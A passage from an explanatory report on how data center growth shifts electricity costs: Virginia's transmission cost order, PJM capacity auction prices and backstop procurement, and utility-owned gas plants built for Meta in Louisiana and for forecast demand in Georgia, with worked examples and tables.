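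The amount the builder owes depends on how many years of revenue the utility counts. The data center in the example would pay about $15 million a year toward the old network. If the utility counted four years of this revenue, the builder would owe $140 million of the $200 million cost. The builder would owe $50 million if the utility counted ten years, and nothing if it counted all 14 years of a Virginia contract.

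Spanberger said that the order makes data centers pay "the full cost" of the transmission they require. That overstates what they pay, because revenue that goes toward a data center's own line can't also help pay for the network it shares with everyone else. Counting that revenue toward the line does address the companies' fear of paying twice, and the commission wrote that it wanted an allocation that was fair "but not excessive."

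The commission also changed how Dominion divides the shared pool. It kept the 12CP method but adjusted it for the new 85 percent minimum, so a large customer counts for at least 85 percent of its contract capacity even if it uses less. Utility Dive quotes the commission's estimate that this lowers the residential share by up to 2.84 percent and raises the GS-4 share by up to 4.33 percent.

The increase in a typical household's monthly bill fell from $2.90 to $0.94 after Dominion included the 85 percent minimum and updated its count of customers returning from other suppliers. Dominion filed the lower number on June 30, a month before the commission's order, although some reports credit the commission with the reduction. The reduction also doesn't measure what the upfront payments will save, because those payments apply only to future connections.

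The governor claims that the order will save Virginians "hundreds of millions of dollars," but TechInformed notes that the governor's office published no calculation. The amount is plausible given the scale of construction. Dominion listed 203 transmission projects in its 2024 plan, and an official at the commission testified that data centers were the largest single driver of such projects and their costs. But nobody can calculate the savings until Dominion and the commission settle which facilities qualify and how much revenue to subtract.

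### What Virginia's customers still share

All customers will still share the cost of much of the new construction. The Piedmont Environmental Council's *State Corporation Commission Says Virginians Should Not Pay for Data Center Transmission* (2026) points out that the order is not retroactive, so it does not apply to lines that the commission has already approved, such as the Germanna line in Culpeper. The order also does not cover power plants.

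The largest open question is who pays for the wider network. States Newsroom's *SCC orders Dominion to develop tariff to assign more transmission costs* (2026) gives the example of Valley Link, a planned 115-mile, 765-kilovolt line that would bring power toward the data centers of Northern Virginia. The commission said it might one day charge the cost of such a line to the GS-5 class. It could instead add the cost to individual upfront payments or keep the current allocation, and it wanted "a more deliberate approach" before choosing.

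Whether a single customer or a whole rate class pays for new lines matters to companies as well as households. An upfront charge falls on the newcomer. If the whole GS-5 class pays instead, established data centers help cover lines that their newer competitors need, and the newcomers don't have to raise the money at the start.

Cooperatives have their own reason to prefer upfront payments, which keep a line's cost out of the transmission revenue requirement that Dominion shares with the cooperatives that use its network. A charge to GS-5 would only change how Dominion's retail customers divide their part, and the cooperatives would still owe their share of the line. This may be why Old Dominion Electric Cooperative backed the but-for test.

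Michael Goggin, a consultant who testified for the environmental group Appalachian Voices, thought the debate addressed only part of the problem. He argued that Dominion plans too many projects on its own and should put more of them through PJM's competitive process, which could lower costs for everyone.

Dominion had until October 29, 90 days after the order, to file its new policy, which the commission will review in a separate case. In September, Microsoft acted to preserve its right to challenge the order. DiGangi (2026), in *Microsoft ‘preserving its ability’ to challenge data center transmission costs decision*, gives November as the deadline for a formal appeal. It is unclear whether Microsoft filed one.

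### The federal proposal and FERC's orders

In October 2025, nine months before Virginia's order, Energy Secretary Chris Wright made a broader proposal. It would have required customers above 20 megawatts that connect directly to interstate transmission to pay 100 percent of the cost of network upgrades assigned to them in the grid operator's studies. Those could include upgrades deep in the shared network, whose costs Virginia has so far left shared among customers.

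Instead of adopting this rule, FERC ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction on June 18, 2026, to show why their tariffs were still fair without clear and consistent terms for large customers, or else to propose changes. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) describes the orders as less than the Trump administration wanted, though they put the operators on a "short leash." FERC must find an existing rule unjust or unreasonable before it can impose a new one, and these orders start that process.

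The orders deal with cost shifts among the utilities and other companies that buy transmission service, which was what Buckeye complained about. They leave cost shifts among retail customers to the states.

Consumer advocates from five states have complained that FERC's order to PJM leaves out shared network upgrades. If they are right, a reform could correctly assign the cost of every dedicated substation and still not address the larger cost of shared upgrades. In the worked example, the regional line costs twice as much as the data center's own equipment.

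FirstEnergy, which owns several utilities in PJM's territory, has suggested an approach used for gas pipelines. A pipeline company that wants to expand normally signs long contracts with the new users first. Under FERC's pipeline policy, existing users should not subsidize the expansion, so if the added capacity costs more than the old average, the new users generally pay a separate, higher rate. Applying the same principle to the grid would move the cost of shared upgrades onto data centers, which would pay it through their rates over many years.

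The comparison with pipelines has limits. A pipeline company knows which customers have contracted for the added capacity and how much gas each may ship. A new transmission line changes how power flows over existing lines, so it may benefit customers who never contracted for it. Someone would still have to decide how much of each line's cost to charge to data centers, the question Virginia postponed.

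The grid operators made their filings in November 2026. If their changes fall short, FERC can write the rules itself. Howland (2026) reports in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* that Commissioner David LaCerte warned them of this in June and called it "a statement of duty."

### Paying up front or over decades

For a builder, the timing of a payment can matter as much as its size. The table below shows payments for the $200 million substation and line from the example over a 14-year contract. For the upfront payment, the builder is assumed to owe the full cost, with no revenue subtracted, and to repay a loan in equal installments. The interest rates, 5 percent for a very strong borrower and 10 percent for a weak one, are illustrative.

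| How the data center pays | First year | Total over 14 years | Cost left for others if it then leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its usual share of the common pool | $1.9 million | $23 million | $130 million |
| The whole cost, through its rates | $19 million | $234 million | $130 million |
| Up front, borrowing at 5 percent | $20 million | $283 million | None |
| Up front, borrowing at 10 percent | $27 million | $380 million | None |

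An upfront payment protects households best, because the utility has nothing left to recover if the data center leaves. It costs the builder more over the contract than paying the whole cost through rates, mainly because the builder pays off the entire line in 14 years, when through rates it would pay off only about a third. The weak borrower also pays about $7 million a year more than the strong one for identical equipment. This is a disadvantage but not a decisive one, since the same data center would spend about $100 million a year on electricity at a hypothetical 5 cents a kilowatt-hour.

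The harder part is probably raising the money before the site earns any rent. Under Virginia's formula, a 250-megawatt data center must also post $375 million in collateral, or $112.5 million with the full credit reduction. Unless Dominion lowers the collateral for builders that have already paid for their lines, a builder with weak credit could need $575 million in cash and guarantees, compared with $312.5 million for one with strong credit. A bank guarantee can cover the collateral, but the builder has to spend the $200 million for its lines and will not get it back.

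The voluntary payments that Amazon wanted might have favored rich companies more than the mandatory ones do. A builder with plenty of cash could have paid to connect sooner than one without it. When every large customer has to pay, paying no longer gets a builder connected faster, although one that cannot raise the money may not get connected at all.

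## The PJM power market: capacity prices that reach every customer

A data center that pays for every line and substation it needs can still raise its neighbors' bills, because it also competes with them for a limited supply of power plants. PJM, the regional grid operator, runs a capacity market that pays plants to be available in a future year, and electricity users across the region share the cost. That yearly cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in the July 2024 auction and has exceeded $16 billion in each of the three auctions since.

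### How PJM buys capacity

Power plants in PJM earn money by selling electricity hour by hour. They can also earn capacity payments for committing to be ready to run when the grid needs them most. PJM buys this capacity at auction, one June-to-May year at a time.

PJM bases its supply target on a forecast of the region's peak demand, which includes the large new users that local utilities expect. It adds a reserve margin, now 20 percent, that should keep shortages to about one day in ten years. It counts each plant at less than its full output because some plants will be out of service when demand peaks. PJM uses these figures to draw a demand curve, which sets a high price when supply falls short of the target and a lower one when supply exceeds it.

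Plant owners then offer the lowest price they would accept, and PJM takes the cheapest offers first. Every plant PJM accepts receives the price at which the offers meet the demand curve, even if its owner asked for much less. PJM bills the region's utilities and retail suppliers, largely according to their customers' peak demand, and these companies pass the cost on to their customers.

Suppose a region needs 100,000 megawatts of capacity and buys it at $100 per megawatt per day, which comes to $3.65 billion a year. New data centers add 3,000 megawatts, or 3 percent. The only plants left are old ones whose owners want $200, so the price doubles for everyone and the total rises to $7.52 billion. The data centers pay $219 million, which covers the extra plants in full. Everyone else pays $3.65 billion more for the plants they already had, which is 94 percent of the increase. A household that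 uses 2.25 kilowatts at the peak, as in the first section's example, pays $164 a year for capacity instead of $82.

The extra $3.65 billion goes to the owners of existing plants. In theory, a high price gives investors a reason to build new plants, which then bring the price back down.

### Results since 2024

The prices, totals and reserve margins below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The last column gives estimates from Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor. The first two estimates are derived from its published totals and percentages.

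| Auction | Year covered | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost | Reserve margin (target) | Amount due to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last one before July 2024 | 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% (17.7%) | – |
| July 2024 | 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% (17.8%) | $9.3 billion |
| July 2025 | 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% (18.6%) | $7.3 billion |
| December 2025 | 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% (20%) | $6.5 billion |
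| July 2026 | 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% (20%) | $6.3 billion |

Customers do not pay all of these totals, because a utility is protected from the auction price for any capacity it owns or has bought under a long contract. The first jump also looks larger than it was, because Dominion's customers in Virginia were outside the auction for 2024/25 and joined it the following year.

The last three prices are all at a cap. After the July 2024 auction, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, reached an agreement with PJM to limit the price for two years, and FERC extended the limit in April 2026. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026) reports that the commission wanted to keep prices stable while PJM works on larger reforms. The arrangement also includes a minimum price, $175 in the latest auction, to reassure plant owners.

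The monitor estimated that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion over the first two capped auctions, Utility Dive reported. When PJM reran the July 2026 auction without the cap, the price was $554.72 across most of the region and $776.69 in northern Illinois. Those prices would have cost customers an additional $13.3 billion and bought only 77 more megawatts, so the cap barely reduced supply in the short run. PJM warns that the cap may discourage investment over a longer period, an effect that a rerun with the same offers can't show.

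With the price at its limit and nearly every available plant already accepted, further demand increases the shortage instead of the price. The December 2025 auction left the region as a whole short of its reliability target for the first time, by about 6,500 megawatts, and the July 2026 auction left it short by 6,831. PJM may still be able to serve everyone in the years those auctions cover, but households and other customers share the risk of having less spare capacity if plants fail or the weather is extreme.

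Capacity made up about 16 percent of PJM's wholesale costs in 2025, up from 6.5 percent in 2024, according to Utility Dive. Electricity itself made up 60 percent, and its cost rose by more in dollars. The 2025 capacity figure covers only seven months of high prices, because the first of them took effect in June.

### The monitor's estimate and its critics

Monitoring Analytics estimates how much data centers add to capacity costs by rerunning each auction without them in the demand forecast and comparing the result with the actual cost. For the December 2025 auction, Monitoring Analytics (2026) found a difference of $6.5 billion, equal to 65.5 percent of the rerun cost and 40 percent of the actual total. In Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026), the firm's president, Joseph Bowring, put the difference for all four auctions at $29.4 billion of the $63.6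 billion total, or 46 percent.

The estimate fell from $9.3 billion to $6.3 billion even as forecasts of data center demand rose. This is probably because the cap limits the actual cost, from which the monitor subtracts the cost in the rerun.

These figures measure how much data centers added to the region's total capacity cost. They added less than that to other customers' bills, because data centers pay the auction price on their own demand. The rerun also removes existing data centers as well as new ones, and it is a matter of judgment whether an existing data center caused this year's shortage any more than an existing steelworks did. The case for blaming data centers is much stronger for new demand, since they account for nearly all of the growth PJM expects.

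Another objection is that PJM's own methods raised the price. Researchers at SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the AI industry, rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) argues that errors in that model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. PJM's records offer some support for this. PJM changed how it credits plants for reliability in the same auction in which the price first jumped, and its report attributes part of the later fall in supply to that change.

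The two explanations are compatible. In the invented region, the price would have stayed at $100 if either the data centers had not come or PJM had credited existing plants with another 3,000 megawatts. When supply is this tight, each of several causes can account for the whole increase, so adding or subtracting the monitor's and SemiAnalysis's figures makes no sense. The monitor's figure is still a fair answer to the narrower question of what the auctions would have cost without data centers under the rules PJM used.

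### Few new plants

The high prices have brought in very little new supply. In the July 2026 auction, new plants and upgrades to existing ones provided only 525 megawatts, less than half of one percent of the total and down from 774 megawatts in the previous auction.

Part of the problem is that PJM has held recent auctions late. It normally holds them about three years before the delivery year starts, but it held the December 2025 auction only about 18 months before and the July 2026 auction about 23 months before. A new plant usually takes at least three years, so even a high price could not bring one online in time unless it was already under way. PJM also has a backlog of plants waiting to connect to the grid. FERC has approved PJM's temporary fast track for up to ten state-sponsored projects.

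Investors also have reason to hesitate. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), published by New Jersey's utility regulator, argues that investment is unattractive because data center growth is uncertain and PJM is constantly considering new rules. In *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026), Julia Hoos of the consulting firm Aurora Energy warned of "an intervention doom loop" in which high prices lead governments to intervene, scaring off investors and keeping prices high. *The capacity market crisis is a design problem* (Greene and Willey, 2026) argues that competition still works but PJM relies too heavily on short-term prices.

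Longer contracts would help, because a plant that will run for decades is hard to finance on a price set one year at a time. But someone has to commit to paying for all those years, and AEP Ohio faced much the same problem with its transmission lines.

### Forecasts of data centers that may never come

The auction buys capacity for the demand PJM expects, so a planned data center can raise the price even if it is never built. One project can also appear in several utilities' forecasts, and PJM has to work out how much to reduce those forecasts.

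In November 2026, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies calculated that because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large users, the shortfall PJM needed to fill for 2028/29 could drop from about 6,800 megawatts to as little as 630 (Howland 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If that estimate holds, more than 90 percent of the shortage announced in July consisted of demand that utilities no longer expect by 2028/29. Even with the new forecast, the July price might not have been much lower, because supply would still have been slightly short.

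Customers cannot get a refund if a forecast turns out too high. PJM can hold smaller follow-up auctions, but the main auction's price stands. The monitor and several state consumer advocates want PJM to take data centers out of the forecast before its next auction. According to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (Howland, 2026), they argue that holding that auction as planned could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

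PJM scheduled that auction for December 9 to 15, 2026, with a cap of $337.83. On November 27, the consumer advocates of Ohio, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Illinois asked FERC to postpone it, and the request was still pending on December 7, according to Liu (2026), in *PJM capacity auction opens December 9*. But PJM is trying to return to buying capacity three years ahead, and every postponement leaves less time to build.

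### A special purchase of new power plants

In January 2026 the White House's National Energy Dominance Council and the governors of all 13 PJM states called on PJM to hold an emergency auction for new generation with 15-year commitments, and to charge the data centers that made it necessary. PJM's board agreed that month to develop such an auction.

PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) sets out the plan PJM filed with FERC on July 31. PJM would buy enough new capacity to fill the 6,831-megawatt shortfall, under terms of up to 15 years. The average price would be no more than $555 per megawatt-day, almost exactly what the July price would have been without the cap. At the full amount and maximum price, the commitment would total about $1.4 billion a year, or $21 billion over 15 years. The plants would also have to enter the ordinary auctions and accept whatever price resulted,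 so the extra supply should lower prices for other customers.

PJM also began matching large users with companies that want to build power plants, so they could sign private contracts. Each qualifying contract would reduce the amount PJM has to buy.

The new plants are supposed to fill a shortage in the year beginning June 2028, but they could start as late as June 2032. Even though PJM would favor projects that start earlier, the region may still have thin reserves for several years. The purchase is also small compared with the growth in demand PJM expects. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* that data center demand could rise by 70 gigawatts by 2038 and that PJM plans only one such purchase.

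Deciding who pays has been the hardest part. PJM does not bill data centers directly, so it would divide the cost among areas of the grid and then among the load-serving entities (utilities and retail suppliers) in each area. State regulators would decide how much of a regulated utility's share reaches households, and PJM acknowledged that the plan depends on those regulators to prevent a cost shift.

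On September 29 FERC accepted most of the plan but suspended it for five months, mainly over how PJM would divide the cost. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) describes the version PJM filed a month later. PJM would charge each area according to the growth in demand from its large users between the actual summer peak of 2026 and the forecast for 2028/29. Bidding would open on March 1, 2027, and PJM would announce the results on May 10. A load-serving entity that left PJM would keep paying until the end of the term.

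This is closer to cost causation than the ordinary auction, because an area with no new data centers would pay little or nothing. Within an area, households could still pay if the state's rates spread the cost or if the data center never arrived. The Energy Department raised this problem in an October filing with FERC. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the department wanted PJM to "continuously track whether a project enters into service" or is delayed, reduced or canceled, so that the customers responsible could be charged for new generation. Tracking would show whose project had failed, but collecting from that company would still require a contract and some security.

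Bowring, the market monitor, wants to go further and separate data centers from other customers. Data centers would contract for their own generation, and PJM would run a separate auction with 15-year contracts for those that could not. Households would then no longer pay higher capacity prices because of data centers, or buy capacity for data centers that might not be built. This is the most complete protection anyone has proposed, but it would be hard to apply to data centers that already share existing plants with other customers.

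### Cutting off data centers that bring no generation

In January, PJM's board also proposed a plan that would have covered the years before new plants are ready. According to Energy Central's *PJM board calls for backstop auction in data center interconnection plan*, new users above 50 megawatts that brought their own generation would have been connected faster, while those that relied on the grid alone would have had to accept power cuts when supply ran short. A data center that could shut down or run its own generators for a few hours a year would do little harm to reliability, because the grid needs its full capacity only in those hours.

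In June, PJM's staff proposed replacing mandatory cuts with a public registry of large users, which states could use to set their own priorities. PJM's *CIFP Connect & Manage* (2026) gives avoiding "unnecessary litigation" as one reason. The plan that PJM then took to FERC still included an interim service for large users without new generation, and rules for those that brought their own.

FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on October 9. Howland reports that the commission found PJM was intruding on the states' authority over retail customers and thought the plan appeared discriminatory. During a shortage, an old data center strains the grid as much as a new one of the same size, but PJM would have cut power only to the new one. The Ohio companies made a similar argument against AEP Ohio's tariff and lost, but that case was before a state commission with clear authority over retail service.

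The monitor had also failed with a stricter approach. FERC denied the complaint it filed in November 2025 over whether PJM could make large users wait until there was enough capacity and transmission to serve them, according to RTO Insider. For now, any rule that makes data centers accept power cuts will probably have to come from the states. Pennsylvania's utility commission took up the subject in September, as DiGangi (2026) reports in *Pennsylvania PUC to consider ratemaking, ROE and curtailment*.

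### What new generation would cost a data center

PJM's current figures imply that a 500-megawatt data center would have to pay for about 470 megawatts of credited capacity, or about 600 megawatts of typical power plants, if it had to cover its own demand with new capacity. These amounts account for the reserve margin and the discount for plant failures.

| How the data center gets capacity | Cost per year | Length of commitment | Total committed |
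|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary auction at the July 2026 price | $56 million | 1 year | $56 million |
| New generation at PJM's maximum average price | $95 million | 15 years | $1.4 billion |

These payments cover only the plant's availability. The data center would still pay for the wires that deliver its electricity and for the electricity itself, which would cost about $186 million a year at the hypothetical 5 cents a kilowatt-hour used earlier. An additional $39 million a year is not much for a company that has spent billions of dollars on a building and chips.

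Even so, few companies have a reason to volunteer to pay for new plants. A company that does so spends more than a rival that buys at the capped auction price, and both benefit from the extra supply. A faster connection or protection from power cuts could make the expense worthwhile, but FERC has rejected PJM's main attempt to offer that trade. PJM's cap therefore protects households and also makes it cheaper for data centers to rely on existing plants.

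If regulators make new generation compulsory, many builders will find the 15-year commitment harder to meet than the annual cost. Hyperscalers and utilities can sign such a contract on their own credit, although a utility's other customers may then carry the risk. An independent builder with a long lease to a hyperscaler might persuade a plant's owner to accept that lease as backing. A builder or neocloud with weaker tenants would probably have to post security, which would be about $714 million if the seller asked for half of the total, as AEP Ohio does for its wires. Building a 600-megawatt plant instead would cost $1.2 billion at an illustrative $2,000 per kilowatt.

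Local opposition may make that security more expensive. The credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS warned in July 2026 that new taxes, restrictions and moratoriums could weaken the credit quality of data center projects.

PJM's special purchase might be easier on financially weaker builders than a private contract, because the plant's owner would not depend on one builder's ability to pay for 15 years. The load-serving entity would take on that risk and post credit with PJM, and could then demand security from the builder.

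## Louisiana and Georgia: power plants built for data centers that may not stay

PJM's capacity auctions commit customers to a power plant for one year at a time. In Louisiana and Georgia, the commitment lasts for decades because the utilities own power plants and recover each plant's cost gradually from customers. A data center's contract can end long before the plant is paid off. Meta's contract in Louisiana runs for 15 years, about half the usual life of the gas plants the utility is building for it. In Georgia, regulators approved about 10 gigawatts of new supply based largely on a forecast that data centers would come.

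### Meta's contract with Entergy

Entergy Louisiana applied in October 2024 to build three gas plants for Hyperion, Meta's AI campus in the state's rural northeast. The Louisiana Public Service Commission (2025) gives their combined capacity as 2,262 megawatts. Energy Central's *Louisiana PSC Approves 3 Controversial Gas Plants Ahead of Schedule* reports a 15-year contract and a cost of $3.2 billion. *Entergy Wants to Fast-Track Gas Plants for Meta Data Center* (Arbaje, 2025) puts the cost at $3.7 billion or more, including associated infrastructure. Arbaje is an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposed the plan.

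Meta pays up front for the equipment that only it will use, including six substations on its property and two 30-mile high-voltage lines. It pays for the plants through its monthly bills, which include a minimum charge. Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025) also mentions a guaranty from the parent company, credit insurance and an early termination fee, but the settlement terms give no amounts for them.

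Other customers still carry part of the risk. Under the settlement, the plants are "system resources for all [Entergy Louisiana] customers," so their cost goes into general rates, with Meta's payments to offset it. The cost of a 60-mile transmission line between Mount Olive and Sarepta also goes into general rates. Entergy will set aside some of Meta's payments to use in later years. If that money runs out and Entergy earns less than its allowed return, it can ask the commission to let it recover the shortfall dollar for dollar.

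The commission approved the plants without approving the contract, which Entergy had filed only to show that the plants were needed. Regulators can later examine how Entergy manages the contract, but under the settlement, that review doesn't limit Entergy's ability to recover the prudent costs of building the plants. If the contract turns out to be too weak, other customers could still have to pay those costs.

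### A vote two months early

Entergy obtained an exemption from the state's competitive bidding rules, so nobody else could offer the same power for less. It settled with the commission's staff on July 2, 2025, and nine days later with Walmart, the Sierra Club and a renewable energy association. After a three-day hearing, the settling parties asked the commissioners to decide the case themselves instead of waiting for an administrative judge, arguing that the commission should act "at the new speed of business."

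The commissioners approved the settlement 4–1 on August 20 (Tomich, 2025, *Louisiana bets big on Meta, approving major gas power expansion*). Commissioner Foster Campbell, who moved to approve it, spoke of bringing jobs to one of the poorest regions in Louisiana. Entergy had warned that it could lose the project to another state if the decision took too long, according to a Citigroup report cited in Energy Connects' *Entergy to Build Three Gas Plants for Meta's Biggest Data Center*. Consumer advocates, environmental groups and industrial customers objected (S&P Global, 2025, *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center*).

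Opponents had to argue the case in public without basic facts. The public version of *Direct Testimony of Catherine Kunkel*, filed for two of the opposing groups, redacts the data center's demand in megawatts. The groups tried and failed to make Meta a party to the case so they could demand information from it. A year later, in the case about Meta's next expansion, an independent judge recommended allowing subpoenas for information on jobs and power demand, but the commissioners overruled the judge 3–1 (McEwen 2026, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*).

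*Tracked changes* (Hawkins, 2026) also found that an Entergy vice president had twice written or edited commissioners' motions, in matters involving Meta and the carmaker Hyundai. This weakens the case for relying on the commission to review facts that the public can't see, though it doesn't prove that the commission reached the wrong result.

### What remains after 15 years

Suppose a utility builds a $3 billion plant for one customer and depreciates it evenly over 30 years, at $100 million a year. When the customer's 15-year contract ends, $1.5 billion of the cost remains. The customer has fulfilled its contract and can leave without paying the rest.

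If no new demand replaces it, the utility's other customers pay the $1.5 billion and a return on it. At the 7 percent return used in earlier examples, they would pay $205 million in the sixteenth year and $2.34 billion over the plant's last 15 years. If the utility served only the million households in the first section's example, each would pay $205 in the sixteenth year.

The utility can reduce the remaining balance with a longer contract or faster depreciation. The figures below assume that the customer pays the plant's full depreciation and return during its contract. They exclude fuel, taxes and running costs.

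| Arrangement | Customer pays in the first year | Customer pays over the contract | Cost left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-year contract, 30-year depreciation | $310 million | $3.9 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 20-year contract, 30-year depreciation | $310 million | $4.9 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 15-year contract, 20-year depreciation | $360 million | $4.3 billion | $750 million |
| 15-year contract, 15-year depreciation | $410 million | $4.7 billion | None |

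Depreciating the plant over the length of the contract removes the problem, but it raises the customer's first-year payment by about a third. It protects households only if the data center pays that higher charge. If the utility spreads the plant's cost across its customers, households also pay more in the early years.

An exit fee could replace either a departing customer's remaining charges or the whole unpaid balance. A customer that left after eight years would leave $2.2 billion unpaid. Its remaining seven years of charges would total about $1.6 billion, so a fee equal to those charges would fall roughly $600 million short. Neither fee would apply to a customer that left after the full 15 years, unless the contract also required a payment at the end.

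Entergy has a reasonable answer to part of this problem, which is that a 15-year-old gas plant still works, and the utility can sell its output or use it to serve other customers. When Entergy applied, its resource plan already included four other generators that it expected to need between 2041 and 2044, around the time Meta's contract could end. If Meta left, the plants built for it might replace some of these. The settlement requires Entergy to study this possibility and, before proposing any new plant that depends on Meta staying, to find out whether Meta plans to renew.

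This works only if other demand grows as expected, and it becomes harder as the number of plants built for one customer rises.

### Seven more plants, and one in Texas

In March 2026 Entergy asked to build seven more gas plants for Hyperion, totaling more than 5,200 megawatts. S&P Global puts the investment that includes them at $12.9 billion. If Entergy depreciated all of it over 30 years and Meta left after 15, about $6.5 billion would remain undepreciated, on top of $1.6 billion from the first three plants. Four generators planned for the 2040s would be unlikely to absorb this much surplus.

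In its legal notice, Entergy says it expects no additional cost to existing customers and more than $2 billion in benefits. The new site would pay a standard large-user rate that Entergy Louisiana already offers, and would contribute separately to construction costs. But *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* (Hawkins, 2026) reported in November that one of the first three plants was over its original budget. The first contract adjusts Meta's minimum charges over time, which may pass the extra cost to Meta.

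Meta's growth has also affected a purchase separate from both sets of plants. Entergy wants to buy Cottonwood, a 1,263-megawatt gas plant in Texas, for which it originally agreed to pay $1.8 billion, according to *Under pressure, Entergy looks to mitigate cost of $1.8B Texas gas plant* (Walton, 2026). Entergy Louisiana's chief executive, Phillip May, said that "no single customer is driving this acquisition." He pointed to a 2023 plan, written before Meta announced its project, that forecast a shortage from 2027.

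R. Lane Sisung, a consultant to the commission's staff, agreed that Entergy would eventually need more power, but testified that the shortage it expected in the next few years came mainly from how much power Meta wanted and how soon. Entergy may have needed a plant anyway, and Meta may have made it need a large one sooner. In that case, other customers pay for the extra years of ownership. Sisung still expected that, at first, Entergy would have more capacity than it needed.

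In December Meta agreed to reduce that cost. Under the deal, described in *Meta agrees to cover $331 million in power costs under Entergy deal* (Mckendry, 2026), Meta would pay $238 million toward Westlake, another plant Entergy is building, so that other customers would owe less for it. Cottonwood's seller would also cut the plant's price by $100 million, but would recover $93 million of this by charging more for equipment at Meta's second data center. Meta would cover that increase through its electric bills.

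Entergy estimates that Cottonwood would now add $3.60 to a typical household's monthly bill in the first year, down from $7.27. Sisung expects the net cost to fall to 84 cents after Westlake opens, which Entergy projects for October 2030. The commission was due to vote on Cottonwood and the seven new plants on December 16, 2026. Three groups had asked a judge to block the commission's fast-track process, arguing that it adopted the process without telling the public (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

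Meta's offer is good evidence that a regulator can get more money from a rich customer after the original contract is signed. It also suggests that the contract didn't cover all the costs of Meta's arrival.

### Georgia builds on a forecast

Entergy had a signed customer in Louisiana before it won approval, but in Georgia the greater risk is that the customers never come. Georgia Power expected its electricity sales to nearly double by the early 2030s, largely because of data centers, according to *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025), a paper from Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative.

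Georgia's Public Service Commission acted first on the contracts, adopting a rule in January 2025 that lets Georgia Power set special terms, such as longer contracts and minimum bills, for new customers above 100 megawatts. Georgia Power must submit these contracts to the commission for review. The rule lets the utility protect other customers but, unlike AEP Ohio's tariff, leaves most of the details to negotiation.

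In December 2025 the commission voted 5–0 to approve about 10 gigawatts of new supply, enough to increase Georgia Power's capacity by roughly half. The utility's own construction would cost at least $16.3 billion. The commission's staff estimated that customers would pay $50 billion to $60 billion over the coming decades, including financing costs and the utility's profit.

The staff had recommended firm approval for only about a third of the request because it considered much of the demand too speculative. It also warned that the full plan could add $20 a month or more to household bills. It then settled with Georgia Power, which promised that revenue from large users would put "downward pressure" on rates, worth at least $8.50 a month to a typical household from 2029 through 2031.

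That promise is worth about $306 per household over three years, but the plants' costs will stay in customers' rates for much longer. "Downward pressure" means that bills will be lower than they otherwise would have been, so they could still rise. Critics also objected to the timing, because two of the five commissioners had lost their elections the month before and were about to leave office.

Georgia Power replied that large users would pay more than their share of costs, and that its forecast already allowed for proposed projects likely to fail. That allowance is sensible, but its proper size is hard to know. Less than a fifth of the capacity that AEP Ohio counted as inquiries ended in contracts under its new tariff. If a tenth of Georgia Power's $16.3 billion of construction proved unnecessary, the stranded cost would be about $1.6 billion on the first day, as much as the stranded cost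 that Entergy's first three plants would leave after 15 years.

A contract signed under the 100-megawatt rule can't reduce this part of the risk. Its minimum payments bind only the companies that sign, so if the utility builds a plant for forecast customers who never sign, it can't bill them for the plant.

### The case against secret contracts

Martin and Peskoe argue that special contracts let utilities move data centers' costs onto everyone else. A utility can attract a large customer by offering it a price below the cost of serving it, then recover the shortfall by asking for higher rates from the public in a later rate case. Investor-owned utilities profit from what they build, so winning the customer can benefit shareholders even if other customers pay more. In April 2026 Entergy raised its planned four-year investment from about $43 billion to $57 billion, mostly because of power plants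 for Meta, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Need for Gas Power Boosts Entergy Spending by $14 Billion* (2026).

Regulators are supposed to prevent this. Martin and Peskoe reviewed 40 state proceedings on special contracts with data centers and found that commissions often approved the contracts in short orders with little analysis. Few outside parties took part. A household may lose only a little money from one contract, while experts are expensive to hire and confidentiality makes their work harder. As a result, the commission may have only the utility's calculation of what it costs to serve the data center.

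The paper's clearest example of a cost shift comes from Duke Energy, which gave one large customer a $325 million discount to keep it from switching to a cheaper competitor. Internal documents, which became public only because the competitor sued, included a plan to "shift the cost of the discount" to other customers. The customer was not a data center, so the case supports the claim about utilities' incentives better than the claim that data centers are receiving subsidies now. Martin and Peskoe acknowledge that a data center could also overpay, although they doubt that a utility could attract one that way.

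Louisiana fits only part of Martin and Peskoe's account. Ten parties intervened in the first Meta case, and they and the commission's staff sent Entergy more than 1,400 requests for information. The case received much more scrutiny than the proceedings that worry Martin and Peskoe most. But because of the secrecy, outsiders still could not check Entergy's central claim that Meta covers all the additional costs it causes.

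### Entergy's savings in Mississippi

Mississippi has gone further than Louisiana in limiting oversight. A law passed in January 2024 lets a utility sign a confidential contract with a large data center without the state commission's approval. The commission can't later change the contract or reallocate the costs it covers. The utility can also start charging customers for a plant during construction.

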